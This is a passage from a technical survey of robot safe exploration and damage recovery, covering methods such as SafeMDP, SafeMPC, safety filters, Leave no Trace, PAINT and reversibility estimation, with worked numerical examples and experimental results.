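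Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot by shortening a leg, cutting power to a leg, or removing one or two legs. A standard hand-designed gait then reached only 0.03–0.05 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s on the intact robot. After adapting, the robot reached median speeds of 0.17–0.24 m/s. Adapting typically took 8 trials and 66 seconds, or 16 trials and 134 seconds in the slower runs. In tests of 14 kinds of joint damage, a robot arm usually needed fewer than 10 trials to find a way to drop a ball into a bin.

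The variety in the map is essential here because a list of only the fastest gaits for an intact robot might have contained none that worked after the robot lost a leg. Large areas of the map where gaits were predicted to be fast turned out to be useless, and the robot had to find one of the few types that still worked. Popperian trial-and-error with an outdated model generally carries this risk. The robot can learn from a trial that a plan fails despite the model's prediction, but it never tries the plans that the model wrongly predicts will fail, so it can't learn that they would work.

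Intelligent Trial and Error chooses a gait by its predicted speed and uncertainty, without considering where the gait will take the robot or whether the robot can get back. A damaged robot facing a wall, for example, should not test whether it can walk forwards, but the method does not rule out that trial. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, class the method as episodic and point out that most learning methods in robotics need someone to return the robot to the same state after each trial.

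Their own method, Reset-free Trial-and-Error, takes the surroundings into account. It also precomputes behaviours in a simulation of the intact robot, this time hundreds of them, and stores the predicted outcome of each. The damaged robot then repeats a cycle:

1. A planner looks for a sequence of behaviours that leads from the robot's current position to its target. It samples many possible sequences in the model, allowing for the uncertainty of each prediction and for obstacles on a map of the area.
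2. The robot carries out only the first behaviour, for about three seconds.
3. A Gaussian process compares where the robot ended up with the prediction and corrects the predicted outcomes of the stored behaviours.
4. The planner starts again from the robot's new position.

Every step towards the target is also a trial the robot learns from, so it has no separate learning phase. Planning and updating took less than a minute per cycle. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot and on simulated and real six-legged robots, with damage such as a missing leg or a faulty motor. The robots recovered most of their ability to get around an arena with obstacles, without human help.

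This removes the need for resets, but the robot still doesn't look for a return path. The planner rewards reaching the target and penalizes only states that the designer has marked as failures, such as collisions, so a plan that goes through a one-way door on the way to the target would get no penalty.

### Doing without a model

Some later work does not use prediction. Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025), in *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, are working towards robots too small to carry a simulator. Their controller is a network of 500 randomly connected on-off switches, and the robot adapts by randomly changing which switches its sensors feed into. It alternates between trying a new change and running the best version so far. All the trials took place in simulation, but the simulated robot tried each change without first testing it in a model.

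After damage to the connections from its sensors, the robot usually recovered much of its performance, and it recovered faster when it started from its old controller than from a random one. It recovered much more slowly than the six-legged robot, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. In the collision-avoidance task, Baldini and colleagues allowed 480 periods of 150 seconds after the damage, or 20 hours of simulated time, though much of the recovery came early. A method that needs hundreds of trials is practical only where a bad trial does little harm.

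The robot must also be able to tell whether a trial went well. Baldini and colleagues damaged the controller's connections to the sensors and motors but left the sensors intact, so the program that scored the robot still received correct readings. Damaged sensors would make the scores wrong too. Even with working sensors, the score could mislead. A robot with one motor at half speed scored higher at avoiding collisions than an undamaged one. It drifted into a curve that suited the square circuit, and the scoring program counted this as driving straight because it registered only whether each motor was on.

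### The whole procedure

The consequence engine rejects harmful actions, the damage-recovery robots learn from wrong predictions, and Gavšin's module looks for a way to undo an action. None of them does all three. Put together, the steps would be:

1. **Propose.** The robot lists several different plans for its task.
2. **Reject.** It runs each plan in the model and discards those that lead to harm or a dead end.
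3. **Require a return path.** It divides each remaining plan into stages that end at checkpoints. From each checkpoint, it searches the model for a route back to a safe state, and discards the plan if there is none at an acceptable cost.
4. **Act.** It carries out the best remaining plan as far as the first checkpoint.
5. **Compare.** It checks the actual state against the predicted one. If they agree, it goes on to the next checkpoint.
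6. **Return and revise.** If they disagree, it corrects the model, looks for a return path from where it actually is, goes back and proposes new plans.

In the corridor, suppose the robot wants to push the box to the end wall and must always be able to reach a charger. The model predicts no harm, and the robot can back up to its charger before and after the push. It drives up to the box, which is the first checkpoint. If worn wheels leave it well short of the box, it backs up to the charger, lowers its estimate of how far it moves per turn of the wheels, and plans again. If it continued instead, it would start the push from the wrong place.

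Step 3 also means that this robot will never deliver the parcel, because every plan that reaches the shelf goes through the self-locking door.

The designer has to decide how large a disagreement justifies turning back. A Gaussian process gives a range for each prediction, so the robot could turn back whenever the outcome falls outside the range that should contain 95% of outcomes. Even if the model is correct, the robot would then turn back needlessly at one checkpoint in 20 on average. If the checks are independent, it has only a 36% chance of completing a 20-checkpoint plan without a false alarm. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but lets the robot go further on a wrong prediction. Using fewer checkpoints has the same drawback, since errors accumulate over longer stages.

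### The return path depends on the model being tested

The procedure's main weakness is that the robot predicts its return path with the same model it uses for the plan. The robot needs the return path most when the plan has gone wrong, and a failed plan is evidence that the model is wrong.

Suppose the corridor robot's model includes the storeroom door but not the lock. In step 3, the robot finds that it can easily drive back out through the door. It goes in, the door locks, and the comparison in step 5 reveals the error. But by then the robot is locked in, and it can't leave even if it corrects its model perfectly.

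A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say the outward plan fails 10% of the time and the return path also fails 10% of the time. If the two failures were independent, both would happen in 1% of trips. Now suppose that in 8% of trips the model is wrong about something that both depend on, such as how well the wheels grip the floor, and that both then fail. To keep each total at 10%, each must fail independently in about 2.2% of the remaining trips. The probability that both fail is then

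0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

or 8% instead of 1%. Among the trips where the outward plan fails, the return fails about 80% of the time. The robot's records could correctly show a return path that works nine times out of ten, yet it would work only one time in five when the robot needed it because the plan had failed.

The problem is especially serious for damaged robots. If the six-legged robot has lost a leg and has no record of the loss, its map overestimates how well it can walk both towards a target and away from it. The 3-degree error in the corridor experiment would similarly have affected a simulated return as much as the simulated outward trip.

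Some return paths depend less on the doubtful part of the model than others. Both damage-recovery methods assume that behaviours which do not use the damaged part still work much as they did in simulation. By the same reasoning, a robot testing a fast new gait should plan to return with a slow one that it has already used since the damage, even if the model predicts that the new gait would get it home sooner. It could also test the return over a short distance first, taking two steps forward and two back before going further. This would reveal a slippery floor or a weak leg, but not a door that locks once the robot is through it.

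Another option is to require a return path that works under many versions of the model. The planner of Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues already samples possible outcomes for each behaviour, and it could reject a plan if the robot fails to return in too many samples. But the samples vary only in what the model treats as uncertain, so if the model has no variable for locks, the robot gets out of the storeroom in every sample. Control theorists have a stricter version: the designer states in advance how wrong the model can be, and the return has to work for every error within that limit.

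## The view that a robot needs a guaranteed way back to a safe region

Control engineers usually start from such a limit on the model's errors. Before the robot takes a step, they want proof that it can still reach a safe set afterwards, whichever model within the limit is right.

They require a way back to a state in which the robot can remain, but rarely to the exact earlier state. A car heading for a wall gains nothing by going back to where it was half a second ago, because it was already heading for the wall then. It needs to reach a state such as standing still at the side of the road. In the corridor, this standard permits the push and the step but not the door.

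*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. For example, a robot moving at full speed towards a wall a few centimetres away hasn't hit it yet, but can't stop in time. The safe set therefore has to be invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, the robot has some permitted action that keeps it there.

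A robot that adapts as it works improves its model by acting, so the proof also has to hold for its first actions, when the model is least accurate. Some designers use a worst-case bound, which covers every disturbance up to a stated size. Others use a probabilistic bound, which holds with at least a stated probability given the data so far.

### Ergodicity and the trip home

Many exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning have been proven to explore efficiently, but the proofs generally assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that physical systems seldom meet this condition, since a crashed helicopter can't recover on its own. The corridor isn't ergodic either, because no policy leads from the lower floor back up the step.

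Their alternative is to let the robot explore only in ways that keep its home within reach, with a probability the user chooses. The robot starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy π_o until a random recall time T, for instance when its fuel runs low. It then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a π_r such that

E_β E[ P(reach s₀ from S_T using π_r) ] ≥ δ

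Here S_T is the robot's state at the recall. The inner average is over the states the robot may have reached while exploring, and the outer one is over β, the robot's belief about which models are likely to be true. A δ of 0.98 allows a 2% chance that the robot doesn't get home.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler definitions fail. One such definition uses the average of all the models the robot considers possible. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so ten pushes would almost certainly be enough. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being shut out permanently.

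The formula requires a single return policy for all the possible models. Requiring only that each model contain some way home wouldn't be enough. If one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a trap, a way home certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which tunnel to take. A list of forbidden states doesn't work either, because an action that is an acceptable risk once may not be one when repeated fifty times.

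This definition is computationally hard to apply. Moldovan and Abbeel show that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. They prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a map where the robot has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain movement. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies don't meet it. In one of their grid worlds, the robot had a 20% chance of finding its return blocked, and the method counted this as 40%.

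They tested the method on a simulated rover, using elevation data for an area of Mars 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't get out of. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was the reduction in the map's entropy, which measures how much the rover learned about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
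| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even a rover with the most cautious setting in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average model did as badly as the unrestricted one. Safe exploration was impossible when the required probability was 1.

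The 0.70 setting looks best, but it allows an almost one-in-three chance of losing the rover, and one good result on one map doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. The score measures only what the rover learned, so someone still has to decide how much losing the rover would matter.

### How the permitted region grows

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, made the problem easier by removing chance from the robot's movements. In their method, called SafeMDP, the robot knows where each action leads, and the only unknown is which places are safe. Every state s has a safety value r(s), which must be at least h. The robot begins in a small set of states that are known to be safe and connected to each other, and repeats these steps:

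1. **Judge safety.** From its noisy measurements, the robot calculates a lower bound l(s′) on the safety value of each state s′ in the permitted set. It assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. It judges a state s safe if l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′, where d is the distance between them.
2. **Check that it can get there.** The new state must be one action away from the permitted set.
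3. **Check that it can get back.** From the new state, there must be a path to the permitted set that goes only through states judged safe. The path can be of any length.
4. **Choose where to measure.** The robot adds the states that pass all three checks. It then looks for permitted states where a favourable measurement would let it judge further states safe, and picks the most uncertain of them.
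5. **Go and measure.** It takes the shortest safe route there, measures, updates its bounds and starts again. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

If h is 0, the lower bound at the edge of the permitted set is 3, and L is 2 per metre, the robot can judge the ground safe up to 1.5 m beyond the edge. If a better measurement raises the bound to 5, the distance grows to 2.5 m.

The third check is necessary for places like a hollow with a smooth floor and steep sides. The floor is safe and the rover can reach it in one move, but it can't climb back up the sides. If the rover later establishes from above that a ramp on the far side is safe, it may enter the hollow, even though it still can't leave the way it came in.

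These checks ensure that the robot can get from any permitted state to any other, which is stricter than requiring that it can always reach some charger. SafeMDP would keep the corridor robot off the lower floor, and would forbid pushing the box if the state includes the box's position. If actions have no random effects, this requirement comes close to allowing only actions the robot can undo, except that the way back can be a long detour.

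Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 m with a crater in one corner. Their rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 to leave a margin. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety check, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe slope. A rover that made both checks but measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The first two results are good evidence that a robot needs both checks.

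### A budget for failure

The risk of losing the way back grows with each step of a plan, as it does with repeated trips. If a robot has a 95% chance of keeping its way back at each of five steps, and the risks are independent, its chance of keeping it through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Steps | Chance of keeping the way back throughout, at 95% per step | Chance needed per step for 95% overall |
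| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 98.98% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% |

If all five steps instead depend on one fact, such as the grip of the floor, they may all succeed or fail together, and the overall chance of success is then 95%. If no two failures coincide, the risks add up and the chance of success is 75%. A designer who doesn't know how the risks are related can rely only on the 75%.

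Turchetta and colleagues describe a "probability budget" that every step beyond the known safe region uses up. Their theorem deals with this by covering the whole run at once. With a chosen probability, the true safety values lie inside the robot's confidence intervals at all states and at all times. If they do, every step is safe, so there is no need to multiply together a separate probability for each step.

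The price is very wide intervals. Their half-width is √β_t standard deviations, with

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where t counts the measurements, B limits how irregular the safety function can be and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide. In this formula, δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, γ_t = 1 and 100 measurements, β_t is at least 130,000.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β_t to 2. Their theoretical formula would have made the intervals more than 250 times as wide, and the rover would probably have found little new ground it could judge safe. They say the smaller value aims for safety in each round, not jointly over all rounds. The rover's lack of safety violations therefore supports the method as a practical design but doesn't test the theorem.

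### Robots that cannot simply stop

The rovers could stand still on any square while they planned. A moving car or drone can't pause to plan, so its way back has to start from the speed and position it will have after the next step.

A robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and makes a new decision every 0.1 s. Its predicted deceleration is 2 m/s², which would stop it in 1 m. But the floor may be slippery, and its guaranteed deceleration is only 1 m/s², which could take up to 2 m. At 2.3 m from the wall, it can drive on for one more interval, because it will then have 2.1 m left. At 2.1 m it has to brake, because another interval would leave only 1.9 m. If it learns from a few tests that it can always brake at 1.6 m/s² or better, it needs only 1.25 m, so it can go closer to the wall and still be guaranteed to stop in time.

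Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure called SafeMPC. The designer supplies a safe region and a simple controller that keeps the robot inside it. For a car, this could be a controller that holds the middle of the lane at low speed. At every time step:

1. The robot looks for a sequence of T control actions. For each one, it predicts a region of possible states, which should contain the true state with high probability.
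2. It accepts the sequence only if every region satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region.
3. If it finds such a sequence, it carries out the first action and begins again.
4. If it doesn't, it carries on with the rest of the last accepted sequence, which ends in the safe region, and hands over to the simple controller there.

The robot starts in the safe region, so it begins with a way back. After each step, it has either a new backup trajectory or the remainder of the old one. Failing to find a plan therefore does not put it in danger, as long as the predicted regions are right.

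Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, which had to stay upright while the program learned how it moved. With T = 1, the program could go only one step outside the safe region and learned little. It learned most with T = 4. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the prediction was so large that fewer plans passed. Looking further ahead for a way back therefore helps only if the model can predict that far well enough. The experiments, like those of Turchetta and colleagues, used a small fixed value for the width of the intervals instead of the theoretical one.

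The same check can run separately from the program that controls the robot. Schoellig and colleagues describe predictive safety filters, which take an action proposed by any controller and look for a backup trajectory that begins with that action. If one exists, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that has one. This would suit the simple online adaptation method that alters a controller at random. An altered controller that ignored a precipice could drive the robot only as far as the last point that has a backup trajectory, as long as the filter's model included the precipice.

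Reachability analysis instead computes the whole safe set in advance. The computer starts from the states that break a constraint and works backwards, marking every state from which the robot can't avoid reaching one. The remaining states approximate the largest possible safe set, and checking whether a state is in that set takes little time during operation. But the standard method needs a grid over all the state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Planning a backup trajectory requires only a small safe region, but it takes more computation while the robot is moving.

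The timing of a filter's backup check can matter as much as its method. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. Two of the filters tested only an immediate or almost immediate retreat to the pocket. They left the robot's own controller in charge at 55.3% and 28.8% of the steps, and the robot kept retreating without ever reaching the goal. A third filter, called gatekeeper, also tested whether the robot could continue for up to 10 seconds and then take shelter. It left the controller in charge at 87.5% of the steps, and the robot got through.

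The goal area also counted as safe, so the robot could reach safety by going forward as well as by turning back. Gatekeeper can approve a move after which an immediate retreat would fail, if continuing for a while brings the robot to a point from which the backup works. The robot then always has a certified way to safety, though for part of the trip it must go forward to get there.

In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) apply the check to experiments the robot makes to improve its model. The robot first computes a cautious backup trajectory for the whole mission. It may leave this trajectory for an informative detour only if the detour is safe for every model still possible, rejoins the backup and keeps the mission within a cost budget. A ship that has to steer a zig-zag to learn how it handles could use such a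 test to decide when it has enough room. So far, Naveed and colleagues have tried the method on a simulated quadrotor.

### A race car with a cautious driver in reserve

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, SOOPER, on hardware. SOOPER falls back on a cautious policy instead of returning to a particular region. The designer obtains this policy beforehand from a simulator or recorded data. It may be slow, but it has to be safe on the real robot.

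SOOPER gives each run a budget for unsafe behaviour. Before each action of the new policy, it adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. With a budget of 10, for example, a cost so far of 4, a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 2 give 9, so the new policy may act. On less familiar ground, the penalty might be 4. The total is then 11, and the cautious policy takes over. (The actual calculation also gives later costs less weight.)

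The new policy trains in the learned model, where a run ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to intervene. The new policy then gets only the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn from that point, so it learns to avoid such situations when doing so earns more.

The robot was a fast remote-controlled car, steered 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car finished with about twice the cautious policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is valuable evidence because the car learned on the real track, with real delays in its motors and measurements.

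However, the guarantee is weaker than Koller's in one respect. It limits the expected total cost of a run, so it allows a single bad collision if most runs go well. The method also assumes that the car is reset after each run. A robot that has to adapt on its own doesn't get these resets, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without them as an open problem.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
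| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a minimum probability of getting home | the robot's beliefs give realistic probabilities | the real chance of return may be far lower |
| Turchetta and colleagues | no visit to an unsafe state, with high probability | known movements, a safe start, and safety that changes gradually | a sudden drop between two measured points can pass as safe |
| Koller and colleagues | constraints hold at every step, with high probability | a smooth model error within a known bound, and a working safe controller | the backup trajectory may end outside the safe region |
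| Wendl and colleagues | expected cost within the budget, with high probability | a cautious policy that really is safe, and realistic estimates of uncertainty | the fallback may come too late or be dangerous itself |
| Worst-case reachability | no violation under any permitted disturbance | no disturbance larger or of another kind | the robot may already be in a state it can't save |

The proofs don't limit how much harm can follow when an assumption fails, and the robot may have no sign that one has failed. Several of the assumptions also depend on numbers that somebody has to supply, such as L, the maximum rate at which safety can change. Setting L too low makes the robot treat places as safe without enough evidence, while setting it too high keeps the robot close to where it started.

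Wear and damage are a particular problem for robots that adapt. SafeMPC learns one fixed description of how the robot moves. If a motor weakens halfway through, the old measurements no longer describe the robot accurately, but they still make the intervals narrower. In the theoretical version of SafeMDP, the set of states judged safe can never shrink, so a slope that the rover could climb last week would remain permitted after its motors had become too weak to climb it. A designer could discard old data after signs of damage, but the robot would then have to restart from a safe set that may itself have changed.

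Safety filters have failed in hardware tests when their assumptions did not hold. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. A reachability-based filter relied on a model in which the drone kept its heading and speed. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the two collided. A filter trained to allow for harmful departures from the model avoided the collision. In *Layered Safety* (2026), which also tested a four-legged robot, a predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly for moving obstacles. A faster filter failed because it looked only a short time ahead and its model ignored the limits of the motors. A combination of the two had the highest success rate.

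Worst-case planning keeps a robot safe when its assumptions hold. In *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023) simulated a racing vehicle among obstacles under random, wave-like and adversarial disturbances. A reachability planner had no failures under any of them, while an ordinary planner failed in 60% of cases under random disturbances and in all cases under the other two. Snyder and colleagues criticise worst-case methods as too conservative and propose a controller that adapts to the disturbances it meets, but their results give this criticism only modest support. Under random disturbances, their controller's average penalty for effort and deviation was 0.51, against 0.55 for the reachability planner, a difference within the margin of error. Their controller also failed in 6% of cases under random disturbances and 26% under adversarial ones.

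A robot can also stay safe but fail its task. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), some quadrotor runs avoided collisions but didn't reach the goal, because the main controller was poor and the filter could only correct its commands. A weak backup can also keep a robot from its goal, since the robot is allowed to go only where the backup can return it to safety. Designers can enlarge that area by training the backup. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned recovery policy raised the share of recoverable quadrotor states from 60% to 84%.

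## The view that robots should learn to recover by trying

Certifying a safe set requires knowing in advance how wrong the robot's model can be. That may be unknown for a robot with a worn motor in an unfamiliar building. The alternative is to let the robot make mistakes and learn from them how to recover.

The case for learning to recover by trying is that many mistakes are survivable. If an arm knocks a cube off a table, somebody can put it back in a minute, and the robot gains an example of a failure that its simulator might never have produced. A way back learned on the physical robot also accounts for the actual friction and wear. The drawback is that the robot may have to make each kind of mistake at least once.

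### Practising the way back along with the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies side by side. A forward policy tries to do the task and a reset policy tries to restore the starting conditions. The reset policy also has a veto over the forward policy:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reward that the reset policy would go on to earn after that action. If that reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability of getting back.
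3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an "early abort".
4. Otherwise the forward policy carries on until its time is up, and then the reset policy takes its turn.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program assumes that the robot is stuck and calls for a "hard reset" by a person.

With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would take an action with an estimated 60% chance of return and refuse one with 30%. The estimates rise as the reset policy improves, so the robot may then go further from the start.

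The reset policy's reward determines what the robot learns to restore. Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah running on a cliff for standing upright near the origin, which depends only on the robot's own body. When the task was to push a puck with an arm, they rewarded bringing the puck back.

All the experiments were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. The arm eventually pushed the puck as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many hard resets. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended up running better, because it spent less of its training stuck after jumping off the cliff. These figures are medians over only the runs that solved the task, though in most experiments every run did.

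The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the robot most needs them, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 estimates from different random starting values. With only one, the arm failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. The program can abort when any estimate is too low, or only when all are. In the grid world, aborting when any estimate was too low stopped the program from exploring if the threshold was high. The choice of rule made little difference in the more complex tasks.

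Learning to reset helped even where nothing could go wrong. In one task, a simulated arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, a program that practised only the task kept the ball in the cup once it was there, because that earned full reward, so it never learned to swing the ball up from below. The reset policy took the ball out again so that the forward policy could practise catching it.

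In the corridor, the estimate for the self-locking door would fall only after the robot had failed N times to get out and called for help. Eysenbach and colleagues accept that the program can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also point out that the program treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block out of reach.

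### Judging reversibility from the order of events

A robot can also look for irreversible actions in records of what it has already done. If two situations always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters. In any recording, the whole glass comes before the broken one. A rubber ball bounces back up, so "ball at table height" comes before "ball on the floor" about as often as after it.

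*There Is No Turning Back*, the paper Ferret describes, turned this into a training procedure. The program picks two observations from the same run, no more than a set number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network estimates which came first, and the program corrects it using the recorded order, so nobody has to label anything as reversible. When the network is nearly certain of the order, the program treats the step as irreversible.

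The paper proves that if the robot gets back to s with probability φ after taking action a, the estimated probability that s comes after the result of a is at least φ/2. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the robot gets back at most 10% of the time.

This applies only to how the robot behaved in the recordings. Suppose the corridor robot always drives up to the box, pushes it and goes home. It has never backed away without pushing, so driving up to the box looks irreversible, even though the robot could easily undo it. The paper's remedy is to have the robot act partly at random. If it takes every available action with probability at least ρ, an estimate below ρᴷ/2 proves that no return of K steps exists. But this bound shrinks very quickly as K grows. In the paper's example from Sokoban, a puzzle game where a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, undoing one push takes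 17 moves. With ρ = 0.1, the estimate would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to rule out a return of that length. In practice the network has to generalise from similar situations, and the proof doesn't cover how well it does that.

In Sokoban, where only about 1% of actions are irreversible, the program subtracted a penalty from the reward for each action that looked irreversible. It learned to solve all of a set of 1,000 levels, and did so faster than the same program without the penalty. Ferret estimates that about half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push. A ban on such pushes would have made those levels unsolvable, but the penalty still allowed them when they were worth it.

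The paper also tested a ban on moves that looked too hard to reverse, using the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The program chose moves at random and redrew any that were banned. With the right threshold, it kept the pole up for 50,000 steps, the maximum, while two standard learning programs scored 1,152 and 2,801. Ferret concludes that the ban can guarantee safe behaviour "from the very first step".

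For a physical robot, that claim leaves out where the training data came from. The network had learned from earlier random runs, which lasted 20 steps on average because the pole kept falling over. In another test, a simulated robot with the ban never stepped on the grass while learning its route, but its network had learned from a robot that wandered at random, including over the grass. Moving the failures to an earlier phase is a real gain if that phase runs in a good simulator, but much less of a gain if it runs on the robot. The threshold matters too, since the balancing program's score rose steeply between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, and finding that out requires trying values at which the pole falls.

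### Asking a person where it went wrong

A person can usually tell at a glance that a cube on the floor is out of a robot arm's reach. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method that uses such judgments and is designed to ask for as few of them as possible.

Here, a state counts as irreversible if the robot has no chance of getting back to its starting conditions from it. Every later state is then irreversible too, until somebody steps in. A run therefore has at most one point where the robot got stuck, which a binary search can find. The program asks a person about the state in the middle of the run. If that state is reversible, the robot got stuck later or not at all, so the program next asks about the middle of the second half. If it is irreversible, the search moves to the first half. For a run of 25,000 steps, 15 questions are enough to label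 every step.

The program trains a classifier on these labels and uses it in two ways. Whenever it puts a state's probability of being reversible below 0.5, the robot stops its normal work and calls for help. The person resets the scene and answers the questions about the latest run in the same visit. The learning program also treats getting stuck as worse than anything else that can happen in the task, by giving it the value

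(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task, ε is a small margin and γ is the discount on future rewards. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, getting stuck is worth −10, as if the robot lost 0.1 at every step forever.

| Simulated task | Labels with PAINT | Labels if a person judged every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a maze with trenches | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Running at a set speed without flipping over | 8,748 | 3 million |
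| Putting a mug in its place | 1,021 | – |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | – |

The robot called for help 80 times in the mug task and 124 times in the peg task, or about once every 25,000 steps. At ten steps a second, a real robot would call about once every 42 minutes, with 13 to 17 questions each time. The calls became rarer as training went on.

*Leave no Trace* and the penalty method from *There Is No Turning Back* needed many more resets than PAINT in the same tasks, up to 15 times as many. The difference from *Leave no Trace* makes sense, because that method triggers a reset when its reset policy fails, and early in training a failure may only mean that the policy is still bad. The comparison somewhat favours PAINT, since the other two methods got no labels.

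PAINT's classifier is less general than it looks. In the maze, it marked everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the robot could easily have left. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the robot on its route, but it would be a serious error for a robot whose task may change. The classifier can also make the opposite error. If the robot meets its first irreversible states late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the robot will stay stuck without calling for help.

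After deciding that it was stuck, the program could move randomly until the person arrived, to collect more examples of irreversible states. This noticeably sped up learning in the maze, but it wouldn't transfer well to hardware, because a robot with a wheel over an edge should keep still. Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on a real robot. They also assume that the best way to do the task involves only reversible states, which excludes the parcel delivery.

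### Going back to a saved state

*Learning to Undo* reports the most striking numbers of these methods. Besides a table of how often the robot returned to each state, it has a rollback operation. After each action, the program compares the result (the reward plus the estimated value of the new state) with the expected value. If the result is no more than T times the expected value, the program lowers its estimate for that action and returns the learner to the previous state. For example, with an expected value of 10 and T = 0.5, any result of 5 or less triggers a rollback.

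(T has to be chosen with care. If the expected value is −10 and T is 0.5, then a result of −9 triggers a rollback even though it is better than expected.)

In CliffWalking, where the program crosses a grid beside a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, where the program picks up and delivers passengers, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9%. Those illegal actions are mistakes such as dropping a passenger in the wrong place, so only the reduction in falls shows that the method prevents catastrophes. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the rollback accounted for most of the improvement.

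This is a problem for robots because the rollback is one line of code that sets the next state equal to the old one after the program has computed the result of the action. A robot would have to drive over a cliff to observe the result, and it could not then undo the fall.

A robot that tries an altered controller can reload the original easily and exactly, but this restores only the program and leaves the robot wherever the altered controller took it. A simulator can reload a whole scene, but the robot is then testing its actions in a model, and the rollback is only as good as the simulator. In the physical world, the nearest equivalents are a reset policy or a person, and both take time and can fail. The 99.8% is therefore evidence about software that can restore its surroundings, and we can conclude very little from it about machines that can't.

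### Accidents that became rules

The methods so far store what they learn as numbers in a table or a network. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write down what it learned. Their system, RAX, gives a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) access to a robot's cameras, force readings and motor commands. The agent tries a task, looks at what happened, and gradually turns what works into a program that can run without it. It builds up a collection of programs and notes that later sessions can reuse, while the language model itself stays the same.

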